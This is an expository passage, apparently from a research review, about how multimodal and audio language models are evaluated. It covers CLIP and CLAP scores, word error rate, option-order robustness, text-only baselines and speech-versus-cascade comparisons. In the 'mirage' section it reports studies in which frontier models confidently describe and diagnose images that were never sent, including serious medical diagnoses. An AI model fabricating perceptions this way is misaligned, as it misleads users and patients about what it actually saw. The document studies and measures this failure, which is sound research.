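AnyGPT's own score of 0.65 could compare generated pictures with either their captions or real photographs. If Zhan and colleagues used the CLIPScore formula, which multiplies the cosine by 2.5, the cosine between picture and caption is 0.26, a normal value, and the comparison with the other three scores is meaningless. If they compared generated pictures with real photographs, as the SEED team did, all four scores measure the same kind of similarity and only the name is misleading. A bare cosine of 0.65 between picture and caption is unlikely because it is far above CLIP's usual range.

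Even on the second reading, the scores are not strictly comparable. Zhan and colleagues used 30,000 images from COCO's validation set, while the SEED team reports its 69.07 on COCO's test set. That score is also for the 14-billion-parameter version of SEED-LLaMA, whereas the caption score of 123.6 in AnyGPT's table is for the 8-billion version. Neither AnyGPT's last place out of four nor the narrow gap therefore shows how good its images were relative to the others.

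Image-to-image similarity can penalize a good picture for differing from the original. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits countless pictures, so a model can draw it well and still lose points because its dog or beach looks unlike the original. For example, in an experiment by Koh and colleagues, GILL had to draw the last picture of a five-part story. It scored 0.581 when given only the last caption, 0.612 with all five captions, and 0.641 with the four earlier pictures as well. The same network drew the pictures each time, so the gain came from knowing more about the target photograph.

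Reconstructed photographs give a useful reference point for image-to-image similarity. When the SEED tokenizer encoded real COCO photographs as 32 codes each and decoded them back into pictures, the results scored 0.77 against the originals. A model that generates images through this tokenizer is unlikely to do better from a caption alone, so SEED-LLaMA's 0.69 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

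Image-to-text similarity avoids the problem of the single target, and the correlations in the table above support it to some degree, but those ratings concern captions of existing pictures. A generated picture can have faults that no caption mentions, such as a hand with six fingers. CLIP is also poor at tracking which attribute belongs to which object. According to *Don't CLAP*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP matches an image to the concepts in a caption but ignores their relations and order. A picture of a white cat chasing a black dog could therefore score about as well as the correct picture for "a black cat chasing a white dog".

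Someone could remove this uncertainty with little effort by giving all four models the same captions, computing both similarities with one program, and asking people which picture best fits each caption.

### CLAP score and listeners

The CLAP score is the weakest of AnyGPT's measures. *Human-CLAP* compared it with listeners' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well general sounds matched written descriptions. Some of the sounds were recorded and some were generated. The study excluded listeners whose ratings of mismatched control pairs averaged more than 2, which left 2,405 rated pairs for the test, with about four listeners each. The rank correlation between the CLAP score and the ratings was 0.280, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A second version of CLAP did no better, at 0.278.

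Disagreement among listeners limits how high such a correlation can go, especially with only four per pair. But it doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because training CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs raised the correlation to 0.457 on the same test.

The best argument for using the CLAP score to compare whole systems is that random errors cancel out in an average over thousands of clips, making it more reliable than the score of any single clip. But errors that run in the same direction for a whole group of clips do not cancel, and CLAP seems to treat real and generated sound differently. Its correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.338 on generated clips and 0.201 on real recordings.

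For music, *Don't CLAP* tested whether models of this type detect a change in a caption's meaning. The dataset has 400 ten-second excerpts of real music, each with a caption about two instruments. The researchers swapped one property between the instruments, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". In other captions, they swapped the lead and accompanying instruments or the order in which the instruments came in. The two captions contain the same words, but only one fits the music. A model passes if the recording's embedding is closer to that of the correct caption.

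The four models averaged between 43.1% and 51.9%, and guessing would give 50%. Two results were clearly above chance, both on the question of which instrument plays the lead (64.2% and 63.0%), but another model got 33.7% on the same question. No model stayed above chance on all three properties.

The researchers found the cause in the text embeddings, before any music enters the comparison. The median distance between a caption and its swapped copy was 0.007 to 0.030, depending on the model. The distance was larger to a paraphrase with the same meaning (0.062 to 0.122) and to the captions of other recordings (0.37 to 0.71). The models thus represent a caption roughly as a bag of words. The CLAP score is therefore still useful for telling a guitar piece from a piano piece, but it can't show whether the right instrument is distorted.

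To rule out that one caption was more plausible than the other, the researchers also built 300 pairs of mixes from separate instrument tracks. In each pair, instrument A came in first in one mix and instrument B came in first in the other, so each caption was right once. The four models scored between 49.7% and 53.8%.

These findings help to interpret an odd result in AnyGPT's music evaluation, where Moûsai (0.23) and Riffusion (0.19) outscored real recordings (0.16). Taken literally, these scores mean that the generated music matches the captions better than the recordings do, even though the captions describe those recordings.

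Generated music can match a prompt better than a real recording, but only in a narrow sense. A generator given the words "mellow piano" can produce a very typical mellow piano and nothing else, while a real recording may also contain a singer, traffic noise and a change of mood. As with CIDEr, the typical example scores higher than the real one. The lower agreement with listeners on real recordings is consistent with this, although that result comes from general sounds. The scores may also not be comparable, because those for Moûsai and Riffusion may come from another team's evaluation that used a different version of CLAP.

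Either way, 0.16 is not a ceiling, so AnyGPT's 0.11 for music captioning does not mean that its captions are two thirds as good as human ones, and its 0.14 for music generation is similarly hard to interpret. A listening test could settle the question. Listeners would rate how well each clip fits its caption, for real recordings and all three generators' output, and the researchers would compute every CLAP score with the same version of the network. If listeners also preferred Moûsai's matches to the real recordings, its 0.23 would be fair. If they preferred the real recordings, the CLAP score would be unsuitable for comparing real and generated music, though it might still rank the generators correctly.

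### Word error rate and clean-up rules

Word error rate has a clear advantage over the other three. A recording of someone reading aloud has almost exactly one correct transcript, so the score doesn't penalize equally good wordings. It is also easy to interpret. On LibriSpeech, AnyGPT scores 8.5% and Whisper 2.7%, so AnyGPT makes about six more errors per hundred words.

The correct transcript can still be written in several ways, and the program that counts errors will treat each difference as a mistake unless someone removes it first. Researchers call this step normalisation. Suppose the reference is "mister smith paid twenty dollars and he did not complain", and a recogniser writes "Mr. Smith paid $20, and he didn't complain." Nobody would call this a bad transcript, but its score depends on the clean-up:

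| Clean-up before counting | Errors in 10 words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 substitutions, 2 deletions | 70% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 3 substitutions, 2 deletions | 50% |
| Also spell out titles, numbers and contractions | none | 0% |

Normalisation can hide real errors as well. A rule that deletes hesitations such as "um" is harmless for dictation but not for a court record. The rules can also favour one system, as Radford and colleagues warned about their own. When two papers use different rules, the rules may therefore explain part of the gap between their scores. Formatting probably does not account for most of AnyGPT's gap to Whisper, because audiobooks of old novels contain few prices or dates, but one formatting difference in every 17 words would be enough to produce all of it. If the raw transcripts were published, anyone could check by rescoring them under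 several sets of rules, which takes almost no computing.

Word error rate also counts all words equally. If the speaker says "do not take the tablets with milk", a transcript without "the" and a transcript without "not" both have an error rate of 14%, but only the second could hurt someone. For applications like this, people would have to judge whether each transcript keeps the meaning.

The measure covers only the words, not tone, emphasis, pauses or who is talking. This hardly matters for a transcription test but matters more for speech synthesis. AnyGPT's 8.5% on VCTK shows that Whisper could recognise most of the words. A flat, mechanical voice might do equally well, and a recogniser that uses context to predict words may fill in a slurred word that a listener would miss. Speaker similarity measures only whether the voice is the right one. Researchers need human listeners to judge whether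 the speech sounds natural.

### Reordered and reworded options

Multiple-choice scores depend on details that have nothing to do with the picture or sound, even though there is no generated text to grade. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, tested four audio models on three benchmarks, keeping the recordings fixed and changing only the text. They tried all 24 orders of the four options, and seven versions each of the question, the right answer and the wrong answers. One of the seven was the original, and language models wrote the other six. The researchers checked 620 of the rewordings by hand, and all kept the original meaning.

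These are the results on a 1,000-question portion of MMAU:

| Model | Original order | Average over 24 orders | Right in all 24 orders | Lowest score with wrong options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.3% | 72.8% | 63% | 46.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 71.1% | 63.8% | 33% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.2% | 68.1% | 49% | 52.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 62.7% | 58.9% | 43% | 27.1% |

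Reordering the answer options changed the average score only slightly for most models, but it was enough to change the ranking. Kimi-Audio scores higher than Qwen2.5-Omni in the benchmark's original order, which is the best of all 24 for Kimi-Audio, but more than four points lower on average. Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Kimi-Audio was right on about 64% of questions in a typical order, but it was right in all 24 orders on only 33% of them. A model that identified the answer from the recording should rarely change it when the options are reordered.

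Rewording the questions also had little effect on the average score, but rewording the wrong options had a very large effect. Audio Flamingo 2 fell from 63.0% to 27.1%, close to chance, in the worst version. Rewording only the right answer tended to raise scores, to as much as 86.0% for Kimi-Audio.

López and colleagues suspected a preference for long answers, because the reworded options averaged 6.1 words and the originals 4.3. Audio Flamingo 3's results support this. The model chose the longest option 50.3% of the time, although that option was right only 45.1% of the time. It chose the longest option in 77.9% of the cases where that option was right and, calculating from these figures, in roughly 28% of the cases where it was wrong. Length may not be the whole explanation, because one of the two language models that wrote the new wrong options could see the question and the right answer,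 so it may have made some of them more tempting.

Multiple-choice tests remain attractive because they are easy to mark and repeat. López and colleagues recommend keeping the format but testing each model on several versions of each question, with a random mix of changes, and counting a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. On MMAU, with seven such versions, this lowers Audio Flamingo 3's score from an average of 69.7% to 45%. The stricter score is a better estimate of how often the model can answer without guessing, though it also penalises occasional slips. A developer who claims a lead of two or three points would only need to show that the lead remains when the options are shuffled.

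### Marking by rule or by model

Older benchmarks use a fixed rule to score answers that a model gives in its own words. The benchmarks that López and colleagues examined either require the exact text of an option or search the output for a pattern. *Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer* warns that older tests that ask questions about pictures accept only an exact match with the expected word or phrase, which does not suit models that answer freely. If the expected answer is "umbrella", the reply "He is holding a red umbrella" counts as wrong.

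A likely example in the paper's own table is the image-and-text model Emu, listed before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond helpfully to requests. Emu rose from 47.3 to 58.0 on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 52.0 to 40.0 on VQAv2, where answers must match reference answers. Longer answers would explain why one score fell while the other rose, although the tuning may also have harmed some abilities. The 8-billion-parameter version of SEED-LLaMA rose from 44.2 to 66.2 on VQAv2 after its own instruction tuning, so the effect depends on the kind of answers a model learns to give.

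A strict rule distorts comparisons most when it rejects more correct answers from some models than from others. Suppose two models know the answer to 60% of the questions. One replies in single words, and the rule wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. The other replies in sentences, and the rule wrongly rejects 30%. Their scores are 58.8% and 42%, a gap of almost 17 points between two equally good models. A looser rule that accepts any reply containing the correct answer would fix most of this, but if the answer were "umbrella", it would also accept "a cane, not an umbrella".

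The alternative is to have a language model read the question, the expected answer and the reply, and decide whether the two answers agree. It can recognise a paraphrase, but its mistakes are harder to predict, and its verdicts may change when its developer updates it. Captioning offers some evidence on how well such judges work. In the comparison by Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, FLEUR, which is given the picture, preferred the true caption to a version with one wrong word 96.8% of the time, against 85.7% for CIDEr. Its correlation with human ratings on Composite was 0.64, against 0.38 for CIDEr. CLAIR, which is given the human captions but not the picture, had a correlation of 0.61 on Composite but preferred the true caption only 81.4% of the time, less often than CIDEr.

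FLEUR, a judge with 13 billion parameters, was not clearly better than smaller, specialised tools. Its correlation with the Flickr8k-Expert ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.55 for PAC-S++, a refined version of CLIP.

These results concern captions, and judging short answers to questions should be easier. To choose between a rule and a judge for a particular benchmark, researchers could have people mark a few hundred replies from each model and count how often each method's scores differ from theirs. Errors should be counted separately for each model, because a method with a 5% error rate on every model barely changes the ranking, while one with a 2% error rate on one model and 30% on another can reverse it.

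## Whether image questions need the image

In 2026, several groups ran text-only baselines on image questions, using models that were then at or near the frontier.

### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) introduces Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. Each question asks about an image, but the researchers sent the models no image and did not mention that one was missing. GPT-5 flagged answers that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the mirage rate is the share of answers it did not flag. The average rate was above 60% for every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

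The invented details were often precise. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number on a Texas license plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents details about something it did receive. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate of invention to between 90% and 100% for most models. Chat apps reported the missing image more often than APIs did, but the difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

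Gemini-3-Pro also gave diagnoses for medical images that did not exist. Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, and its most common diagnoses included serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. The prompt misled the model by claiming that an image was attached, but a failed upload could also mislead it.

The rate depends on an automatic judge, which seems to work well for this purpose. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging instructions with a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The verdicts agreed well with the labels when the picture was blank, but the judge counted too many mirages when the model being tested had received a wrong picture.

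### Benchmark scores with the pictures removed

Asadi and colleagues next tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. This share is the text-prior rate, which the researchers call a mirage score. It ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. The rate was also high on MMMU-Pro, even though its makers had removed questions that text-only models could solve.

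The prompt contributed to these scores without images by naming the dataset the questions came from. In a separate comparison, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named them. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have learned the datasets' patterns, or some of the test items, from the public web. Another possibility is that the name just indicates what kind of answer to expect.

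When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, compared with removing the image without saying so. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They infer that a model that behaves as if it had a picture draws on patterns that it does not use when it knowingly guesses. One model and one wording are weak evidence for this, since the warning may simply make the model more cautious. There is stronger support for the practical conclusion that guessing prompts, which benchmark builders often use to find questions that need no image, can miss some of them.

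### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The study's most quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every frontier model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus commented in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that with a result like this "you know something is deeply wrong".

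The test is flawed, because its questions and options contain enough clues for a model to outscore people who look at the X-rays. The implications for frontier models are less clear. The small model's score was not zero-shot, because it had trained on the benchmark's own questions, much as the hypothesis-only networks of Poliak and colleagues had. The frontier models had no such training in the experiment, and they scored lower.

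Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separated the effect of clues of this kind from that of general knowledge. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, which asks about space and distance in videos, training raised the text-only score by 17.9 points. One clue in that benchmark is that over half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training lowered the text-only score by 0.7 points, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Models seem to answer MMMU questions without the images mostly from general knowledge.

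Zero-shot testing protects against the kind of clue found in VSI-Bench only while the training data contains nothing made in the same way. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions written from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so the model could make nearly all of the apparent progress without the video.

### Chance, and pictures that the model uses anyway

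Lucky guesses inflate the text-prior rate most on yes/no questions, such as the 430 in VQA-RAD's test. A model that scores 80% with the images would average 50% by guessing without them, a rate of 62.5%. MicroVQA has five options per question, so chance is 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% there without images and 61.5% with them, a rate of 71%, which falls to 57% when chance is subtracted from both scores. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, and the same correction lowers its rate from 47% to 25%. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) also subtracts chance in this way for questions that combine pictures and sound, and reports that text alone accounts for a minority of the models' performance.

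Gemini-3-Pro's figures also conflict with a stronger claim in *Mirage*, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that the images added. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and adding the images raised those scores by 36.7 and 39.9 points. These figures come from the paper's later experiment on cleaning benchmarks, so they may belong to a different run.

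Even after correcting for chance, a high text-prior rate would not show how a model uses the picture when it has one. A doctor who reads that a patient is an elderly smoker coughing up blood may correctly guess lung cancer, but will still look at the scan. Suppose a model gets 60% from the words alone, 60% from the pictures alone and 75% from both. Its text-prior rate is 80%, but it would also keep 80% of its accuracy without the words. Removing either source lowers accuracy by only 15 points because the information in them overlaps.

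Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues indicates that at least one model often does. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same type (such as another patient's X-ray) or a wrong image of a different type. The model answered as if the image fitted the question in 73.9% of cases with a blank image, 37.5% with a wrong image of the same type and 23.7% with one of a different type. If it had ignored the images, the three figures would have been about equal. Its rate across all three conditions was 45.0%, while the other nine models in the main comparison ranged from 49.4% to 88.2%. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL had lower rates, down to 28.1% with 72 billion parameters.

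### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose to remove the compromised questions from a benchmark before comparing models. The procedure, called B-Clean, has four steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images, and note which questions each one gets right.
2. Delete every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it answers correctly as well.
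4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied steps 1, 2 and 4 to three benchmarks and three models. The table gives accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
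| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Models may have answered many of the deleted questions correctly by luck. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them. B-Clean deleted 77% of MicroVQA, so the text did help, but guessing alone would have removed a large part of the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five other models, and it flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would have flagged 69.9%. The figure could fall below chance because their models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, where luck hardly matters.

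The scores after cleaning have the opposite bias. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is below the 20% that random guessing would give. Every remaining question is one the model answered wrongly from the text alone, and when the image doesn't help, the model will tend to repeat its wrong answer. The drop from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore overstates how much of the original score came from the text.

Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute and recommend using them to compare the models included. They note that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. But Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, and the only changes were the other two models swapping places. After cleaning, those two were separated by about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and about 10 on MedXpertQA-MM.

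Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters aimed at predictable answers. They also included a control that B-Clean lacks, deleting the same number of questions at random. For the video model they had trained on template questions, filtering lowered the score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4. Filtering widened the gap much less for most other models, but the control shows that the choice of questions mattered.

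### What the image adds in ten domains

Ahmed and colleagues asked five models 4,751 questions from ten existing benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were one each from OpenAI (GPT-5.5), Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, and the table shows their average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Subject | Without image | With image | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% | 77 |
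| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% | 54 |
| VQA-RAD | Chest X-rays | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| PathVQA | Pathology slides | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Video-MMMU | Educational videos | 39% | 49% | 11 |
| MMMU-Pro | University subjects | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical exam questions | 41% | 43% | 1 |

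The unrounded gains range from 0.012 to 0.773 as fractions. The document benchmarks need the image because no one can guess the total on an invoice. The multiple-choice questions on medicine and microscopy barely seem to need it, at least for these models.

A small gain can also mean that a model made poor use of the image. Ahmed and colleagues' five models got only 10% on MMMU-Pro with the images, while the three in the B-Clean experiment got 68% to 81%. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off long ones. They found a gain of 3 points on MicroVQA, but the images added 18 to 37 points for the models of Asadi and colleagues, which had room to reason. Without the images, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions, so its results rest on a small, unrepresentative set.

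### Why training permits it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the way developers train these models. For each example, the training loss is low if the model gave the right answer a high probability, whatever it based the answer on. A model that uses only the question can still do well, and its best possible loss exceeds that of a model that also uses the image by

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

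where H is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains once the listed information is known. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. The best image-reader has a loss of 0. A model that always gives "no" a probability of 90% has a loss of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If the answer is "no" 99% of the time, the loss is only 0.06, and training has little left to gain by making the model look.

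The training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering when it should say that the image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model answers as if it had the most likely image for that question. People tend to photograph and ask about noteworthy things, which would explain why the invented X-rays so often show disease.

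The argument applies to models that minimise the loss perfectly, and it shows only that such a model can ignore images when the text is informative. Whether a real model does so depends on its data and how it learned.

In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with the correct images raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised how often the model answered questions with blank or wrong images as if the images were correct, from 44.7% to 96.4%. Much of that second increase may come from the short answers in the training data, which leave no room to object to the image. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate for blank or wrong images to 89.9%.

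When Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training, with a refusal as the correct answer, the rate fell to 6.1% and accuracy was 51.8%. But the model also declined 22.2% of questions that came with the right image, up from 1.6%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) instead checks answers before releasing them. Across 14 models, between 57.3% and 75.0% of responses were mirages, and comparing the question and image with a frozen CLIP model reduced this to 7.5%.

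### Looking for the difference inside the model

If a model processes a question differently when it ignores the picture, the difference might be detectable in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

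To get training examples for the probes, they ran every question with and without its image. They labeled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, without the image, that it could not answer. To keep the probes from relying on the question's topic, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where different phrasings, with the same image, got different labels.

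A linear probe on one layer's activations was 75.0% accurate for Ovis and 72.0% for Qwen on VQA-RAD, but only 57% to 68% accurate on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used only the words of the answers got between 45% and 67% across models and benchmarks, so the activations carry some extra information. Probes on the difference between activations with and without the image reached 71% to 97%, but Ben-Levi and colleagues defined the groups by comparing those same two conditions, which may account for some of that accuracy.

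Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from the text without using visual information. In the second, the question leads the model to form an internal picture of an image that does not exist. The second kind would explain why the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues to the answer. Rewriting a benchmark's questions would then fix only the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the activations changed the answers.

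The labels are the main weakness. If a model correctly finds a fracture in an X-ray but would have guessed "fracture" without it, the method labels the answer mirage-like. The probes therefore detect whether the image changed the answer, which is only a rough guide to whether the model used the image.

### Controls that would settle it

The simplest control is to report scores both with and without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) does this for 522 questions that require an inference from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, which makes lucky guesses rare. The best model, GPT-6-astra, scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. Without images, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts. Benchmark designers can therefore write questions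 that need the picture, although this benchmark kept only 522 of 3,466 questions.

A score without images is easier to interpret if the developer also reports the chance level, the prompt, and how often the model declined to answer. Warnings and dataset names in the prompt both change the result, so the runs with and without images should use the same prompt, and a second pair of runs should leave out the dataset's name. Repeating the test several times with the options in different orders would show which questions the model can reliably answer from text alone and which it guessed correctly once.

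Image swaps would show whether a model that can answer from the text still uses the picture. Researchers would pair each question that a model gets right without an image with two real images, one that fits the expected answer and one that makes a different answer correct. For "Is there fluid around the left lung?", they would use an X-ray with fluid and one without. VQA v2 has such pairs, but they were not selected for questions that a given model can answer without the image. If a model switches its answer when the image changes, it uses the image, and its high text-prior rate reflects predictable questions. If it repeats the expected answer, its original score on those questions came from the text. Researchers should compare errors on the unexpected image with errors on questions of similar difficulty that the text does not give away, because a model can also use an X-ray but misinterpret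 it.

Tests of whether models decline unanswerable questions can also give away the answer in the wording. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that in one part of an existing test, a classifier that used only the question text could perfectly separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Swapping the image while keeping the question fixed removes that clue.

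## Whether speech models use more than the words

Foo and colleagues ran the text-only test on eight audio-language models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered questions from three benchmarks, MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, with the full recording and again without it. Foo and colleagues left the recording out entirely instead of playing silence, because silence can itself change a model's answers. They also gave the questions to the text-only language model inside each audio model, in the version that existed before any audio training. These are the average accuracies:

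| Benchmark | With the recording | Without it | Original text model | Chance | Share kept without the recording, after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 42% |

For MMAU, the last column comes from

(44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25) = 0.45

so the models kept a little under half of their above-chance accuracy, less than the text-prior rates of 60% to 72% suggest.

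These averages cover very different models. DeSTA-2.5 scored 28.1% on MMAU without the recordings, close to chance, and 65.2% with them. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% without them and 75.0% with them. Qwen2.5-7B, the text model it was built on, scored 45.5%, so about 15 points of Audio Flamingo 3's text-only score appeared during audio training. It may have learned how people tend to write questions about audio, or it may have seen some of the MMAU questions.

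Foo and colleagues then gave the models fragments of each recording, from halves down to fifths. Among the questions that a model answered correctly only with the recording, they called a question "fragment-sufficient" if at least one fragment was enough for a right answer, and "cross-segment" if none was. Questions that needed the recording made up 22% to 30% of the benchmarks, and only 3.0% to 4.2% of those were cross-segment. But a single lucky guess makes a question fragment-sufficient. A model that guesses independently on five fragments of a four-option question gets at least one right 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the time. The true share of questions that need the whole clip could therefore be several times higher.

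Average accuracy on the fragments is less affected by luck. On MMAU's speech questions, accuracy fell from 67.2% with the whole clip to 57.5% with half of it, while on questions about everyday sounds it fell only from 72.8% to 68.3%. Among the multiple-choice questions, those about speech also depended most on having a recording. Removing it lowered accuracy by 25 to 28 points on the three benchmarks' speech questions. On questions about everyday sounds, accuracy fell 26 points on MMAU but only 3 on MMAU-Pro.

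A question can need the recording without needing the voice, however. If someone asks when the speaker's train leaves, a transcript is enough.

### Comparing a speech model with a cascade

A cascade is a pipeline in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers from it. The text model never receives the speaker's tone of voice, so a speech model that uses tone should beat the cascade on questions where tone matters. AnyGPT's speech recognition test cannot show whether a model uses tone, because word error rate counts only errors in the words.

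Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defined what a transcript loses:

acoustic surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the recording, T the transcript and Y the right answer. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of a set of remarks are sarcastic, so the uncertainty about each one is 1 bit. If the recording shows for certain whether a remark is sarcastic, I(A; Y) is 1. If a reader can be only 75% sure from the words, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so I(T; Y) is 0.19 and the surplus is 0.81.

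Billa hypothesizes that where the surplus is near zero, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The formula doesn't establish this, because it only limits how well each system could do. Two systems with equal information can still use it differently, so the hypothesis needs testing.

A speech model and the cascade it is compared with must share a language model, because otherwise a difference between them could come from either the audio processing or the reasoning. Qwen2-Audio, for example, contains Qwen2-7B, so comparing it with a cascade that uses the newer Qwen2.5-7B would not separate the two causes. Billa therefore paired the recogniser Whisper with the language model inside each of three open speech models: Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. The fourth speech model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash,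 is closed, so Billa could compare it only with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B.

To measure agreement question by question, Billa used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two systems that sort news stories evenly into four topics would agree on 25% by chance, so if they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. Billa found this value for Ultravox and its matched cascade, which uses the same language model, on a four-topic news test. Kappa was 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. On the common-sense questions, it was only 0.65 against the cascade with a different language model, so an unmatched comparison would have made Ultravox look less like a cascade than it is.

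Ultravox and its cascade also often made the same mistakes. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of these shared mistakes the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model. Other shared mistakes began with a recognition error. In one question both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", missed the clue to Canada, and chose New York instead of Toronto.

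### Emotion and sarcasm

The speech models should have had an advantage on tasks where the voice matters. Billa used 2,610 lines from the television series *Friends*, each labeled with one of seven emotions, and 690 television clips labeled as sarcastic or not.

| System | News topics | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Whisper large and Qwen2.5-7B) | 85.0% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
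| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 81.5% | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 51.9% | 68.1% |

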